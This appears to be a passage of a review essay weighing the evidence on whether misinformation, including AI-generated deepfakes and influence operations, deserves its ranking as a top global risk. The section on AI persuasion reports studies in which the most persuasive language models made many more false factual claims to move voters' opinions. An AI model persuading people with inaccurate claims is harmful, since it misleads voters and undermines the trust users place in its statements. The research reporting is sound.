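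The warning about censorship has held up fairly well, although internet freedom began declining long before people worried about generative AI. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors civil liberties, found in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. The authorities had arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online in at least 57 of the 72 countries it assessed, a record number.

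Pakistan fits the prediction more closely. In January 2025 its parliament made it a crime to spread false information likely to cause fear or unrest, with a sentence of up to three years in prison. Journalists protested that the government would use the law against them. In 2024 Australia's government, by contrast, withdrew a bill against misinformation after objections about free speech.

Deepfake sexual abuse has grown much faster than anything researchers have measured in elections. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain some of this more than 260-fold increase, but hardly all of it. Stockwell reports that people also made deepfake pornography of female British politicians during the 2024 campaign, and warns that it could discourage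 women from standing for election.

### The 2026 midterms

Synthetic content became a normal part of American campaigning only after the Forum's two-year period had ended. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI-made ads by May 2026. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the group's count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October.

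In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, published after the vote, Deck (2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies spending of no more than about $62,000 in 2024, although researchers may also have searched less thoroughly then. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

Many of these ads were deepfakes. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The group did not disclose its use of AI, and state law did not require it to. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

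Disclosure laws may have little effect on this. Gueorguieva and her colleagues found no overall difference in how much AI content candidates produced after their state passed one, though candidates for federal office used slightly less. Most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so candidates could often continue as before without breaking them.

In 2024, people mainly feared anonymous fakes that voters would take for real. With these ads, by contrast, the parties and their allies paid openly for fabricated scenes. Some were too absurd to fool many people, but others were realistic enough to mislead. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt genuine footage too. The spending shows that campaigns thought the ads worthwhile, but not that the ads deceived anyone or won any votes.

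Foreign governments also kept trying to spread disinformation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them as genuine.

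The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that the hard part of an influence campaign is reaching people, which AI does not make easier. Both campaigns did best when they relied on the credibility of real outlets and real staff.

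## Do researchers agree that false information is so severe a risk?

Researchers disagree, in large part about what to count as false information. Studies of fabricated news stories mostly find that few people see them. Researchers who also count misleading claims by politicians and established media find a larger problem, though it predates generative AI. Very little of this research compares false information with war or extreme weather, so it tests the Forum's reasons for concern more than its ranking.

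The public argument began within a day of the report, when the statistician Nate Silver recommended an essay by Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, on 11 January 2024. Silver wrote that misinformation as people now use the word is "not really a coherent concept", and compared it to blaming an illness on "the vapours". The conservative blog Hot Air reproduced his post in *Experts declare misinformation greatest threat in the world* (2024). Silver also called the Forum's experts "idiots", according to Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. Hot Air called it "insane" to rank armed conflict only fifth, and suspected that the Forum wanted an excuse for censorship.

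Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech institute at Vanderbilt University, made a more careful case in UnHerd's *Beware the WEF's new misinformation panic* (2024). He described the ranking as "elite panic", the alarm that established gatekeepers feel whenever a new technology lets more people speak in public. He worried mainly about the response, since governments had passed 91 laws against false or misleading information between 2016 and 2022 and had used some of them to arrest journalists. The Forum gave much the same warning in its own chapter.

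Mchangama also argued that only a small group of people believe and share wild conspiracy theories, and cited a finding that 12 people were behind 65% of online vaccine misinformation. That finding shows that a few people produced most of the misinformation, but it could still have reached a very large audience.

### The argument over the definition

In *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Williams said that if false information means outright fabrication, such as the invented story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, there was "simply no way" that it was the greatest risk over two years. He argued that fabrications are a small part of what people read and mostly reach those who already agree with them. He accepted that they can do harm, and gave the British riots of 2024 as an example.

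The term could instead cover all misleading communication, including true facts selected and framed to mislead. Misleading communication plays some part in almost every disaster, since people who make terrible decisions usually believe something untrue. Williams objects that this has always been so, and that nobody can measure whether it is getting worse. To count misleading claims, a researcher would first have to settle the political arguments in which people make them. Such a broad category would also overlap with other risks on the Forum's list. If lies help to start a war, the damage counts towards both risks.

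The survey's definition falls somewhere between the two. It covers only false information that significantly shifts public opinion, so respondents who followed it could reasonably give a high score even if most false information has no such effect. The score doesn't measure how often false information has that effect, which is what Williams and his opponents disagree about.

Williams also compared fake news with nuclear war and economic catastrophe, which would do more damage. But respondents seem to have considered likelihood as well as damage, so they could have agreed with Williams about the damage and still ranked false information first.

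### Are people easy to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, doubts that false information succeeds often. He argues that if listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to ignore what they were told, just as animals that live in caves can lose their sight. Humans rely on each other's word far more than chimpanzees do, so Mercier infers that they must be fairly good at deciding whom and what to believe. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he adds that in nearly all experiments on the subject, people move towards a good argument from a source they trust, though often not very far.

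He also distinguishes beliefs that guide behaviour from beliefs that people merely profess. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents becomes frightened and keeps quiet. People who say that a murderous conspiracy runs the world often do so in public, which suggests they don't believe it in the same way.

The evolutionary argument shows only that listening to others was beneficial on average, among people who mostly knew each other. It doesn't rule out harmful mistakes about things that people can't check for themselves. Mercier concedes that because people judge most news by its source, "everything stops working" if journalists and other trusted sources become unreliable. He doubts that language models will make journalists' work much harder, but governments with little credibility can still gain by making people distrust everyone.

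Stephan Lewandowsky, Sander van der Linden and Andy Norman, who study misinformation and reasoning, replied to the critics in Scientific American within weeks of the report. They pointed to politicians and broadcasters, as well as anonymous websites, as sources of false information, and their best example was vaccination. In one study, Republican and Democratic voters died at equal rates before the pandemic. After Covid vaccines became widely available, excess death rates were up to 43% higher among Republicans, and the gap almost disappeared in the counties with the highest vaccination rates. Another study linked frequent false statements about the vaccines on Fox News to lower vaccination rates among its viewers.

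Mercier argues instead that some people in every society have disliked vaccination since it began, and that they adopt whatever justification is circulating, from autism to the old fear of turning into a cow. This explains why opposition is so widespread, but not why a gap in deaths opened between supporters of two parties in one country. A more plausible reason is what politicians and broadcasters told their followers. Differences in trust in government may also have contributed, so false information may not account for every death in the gap.

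The reply also shows how easily mistakes enter this debate. It cites a poll in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, and concludes that somebody lied to them. The Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question in 2024, and only 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Many of the original answers probably came from people clicking carelessly through an online survey.

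Lewandowsky and his co-authors argue that researchers can often recognize disinformation by signs such as incoherence, cherry-picking and scapegoating. Williams denies that there are reliable signs. He says that emotional language is common in fabricated news but also in honest accounts of terrible events, and that a phrase like "enhanced interrogation" misleads because it sounds calm. Both sides have a point, because a fact-checker can show that a particular claim about a vaccine is false without a test that works on every misleading claim.

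### How many people see it?

*Nature* published both sides of the argument in June 2024. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and highly concentrated among a small share of people. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake news sites made up only 0.1% of Americans' media consumption, including television. Yet Americans guessed that 65% of the news they saw on social media was misinformation.

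| Content | Part of the audience | Its share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 US campaign | 1% | 80% |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% | 70% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July to December 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016 to 2019 | under 1% | 85% |

In the first row, 1% of users account for 80% of exposure and the other 99% for the remaining 20%. The average user in the 1% therefore saw almost 400 times as many of these links as the average user in the 99% (80 ÷ (20 ÷ 99)).

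These figures are evidence against the fear that false stories are changing ordinary voters' minds. They are weaker evidence against a risk of violence, which can start with a few hundred people, so Budak and colleagues want platforms and researchers to concentrate on extreme users. The measurements are also rough because most studies label whole websites, and so count accurate articles on unreliable sites as misinformation and miss false articles on reliable ones. Most also capture little of what people see in mobile apps.

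Most of the data comes from the United States and western Europe, so the research is least informative about countries such as India, where business leaders ranked false information first. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, partly because platforms moderate it less there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent working on false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States.

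In the same issue, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, defended the fight against misinformation as "valid, warranted and urgently required". The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues also hold that falsehoods reach far more people through politicians and journalists than directly online, and that this can do harm. They object that public debate concentrates on social media and its algorithms instead.

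A small effect on each person can also add up if enough people see the content. Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested this for vaccine stories on Facebook in a 2024 study in *Science*. They ran experiments with more than 18,000 people to estimate how different stories changed willingness to get vaccinated, then multiplied the effects by the number of views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more per view. But unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines reduced it an estimated 46 times as much overall, because many more people saw them.

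One of the most viewed stories, from the *Chicago Tribune*, accurately reported that a doctor had died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. Many readers presumably concluded that the vaccine had killed him, though nothing showed that it had. Allen's result is good evidence that misleading news can do harm on a large scale. It provides little evidence that fabricated content is a danger, because most of the harm would have remained even if every false story had been removed.

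In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. They find that it is common enough to worry about under reasonably inclusive definitions. Williams could agree but reply that this finding depends on the wider definition.

Some misinformation researchers have moved closer to the critics. A group from New York University argue in Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* that their field "overstated online misinformation's role in politics". They also describe a flood of lies from the American president, so they are not claiming that political lying is harmless.

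### Can AI change people's minds?

The Forum claimed without evidence that AI had made falsified information more effective. Later experiments show that AI can persuade people, though mostly in long text conversations rather than through the faked videos that worried the Forum.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, which *Science* published in December 2025. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use better methods made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added very little, which counts against the Forum's expectation that personalized campaigns would be especially dangerous. The best combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

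The most persuasive models made many more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. With the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average. This doesn't prove that the false claims were what persuaded people, because the number of claims could also explain the effect. But it complicates Mercier's view. If people sensibly change their minds when they hear evidence, a machine could mislead them by producing convincing evidence faster than anyone can check it.

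In a *Nature* study published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to persuade voters to support one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, but in all three countries those supporting candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

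However, a chatbot can change people's minds with accurate facts, which spreads no false information and may leave them better informed. These researchers also recruited their participants, while a persuader outside a study has to find an audience. If a conversation moves a voter by 4 points but only one voter in a hundred has it, the average effect on the electorate is 0.04 points. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience, and even a small bias across hundreds of millions of users could matter in a close vote.

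### Does false information divide people?

The Forum expected false information and societal polarization to reinforce each other. There is better evidence that polarization spreads false information than that false information causes polarization.

Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and compared their answers with the news they had shared. Those who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news, and they chose stories that made those opponents look bad. Ignorance did not explain the sharing. The same motives also led people to share partisan stories from credible sources, which suggests that these users wanted material to use against their opponents and cared little whether it was true. The study shows a correlation, so it can't rule out that earlier false stories helped create the hatred.

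Budak and colleagues found little support for the idea that media use increases affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Surveys that followed the same people over time suggest that affective polarization predicts media use and not the reverse. Paying Americans to leave Facebook did not measurably reduce their polarization. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook came to view other ethnic groups less favourably, perhaps because they lost contact with them. These experiments cut people off from everything on Facebook, including ordinary messages from friends, so a harmful effect of one kind of post could have gone unnoticed.

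In an experiment published in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested how posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes affect people's feelings towards the other party. During the 2024 American campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that, for ten days, moved such posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The team estimated that a change of this size normally takes about three years.

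This is strong evidence that what people see can increase hostility. But the team selected posts that were hostile, not posts that were false, and a true story about an opponent's misconduct can be as infuriating as an invented one. The experiment supports part of the Forum's prediction but suggests that fact-checking would remove only some of the cause. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that misinformation can be both a symptom and a cause of social problems, so researchers should stop asking which it is.

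### Who gains from calling the truth fake?

The best evidence on the liar's dividend supports the Forum's claim that suspicion can do harm without any fake content. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from written reports or video. Some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

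When participants read about the scandal in a written report, the denial raised support for the politician, and it worked better than an apology or silence. Denials helped whether they stressed that nobody could know what was true or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to back the politician. When participants had watched the scandal on video, the denials mostly failed.

Politicians could already gain by disputing a written story, so the benefit did not depend on deepfakes. Warnings about false information may even help them. Budak and colleagues suggest that people may lose trust partly because others exaggerate how much misinformation there is. People who expect fakes everywhere also have more reason to believe a politician who claims to be the victim of one.

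The finding about video is less reassuring now because Schiff, Schiff and Bueno finished their experiments before ordinary people could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. Participants then had good reason to trust what they saw, but a politician who tried the same denial now could more easily believe that viewers might doubt the recording.
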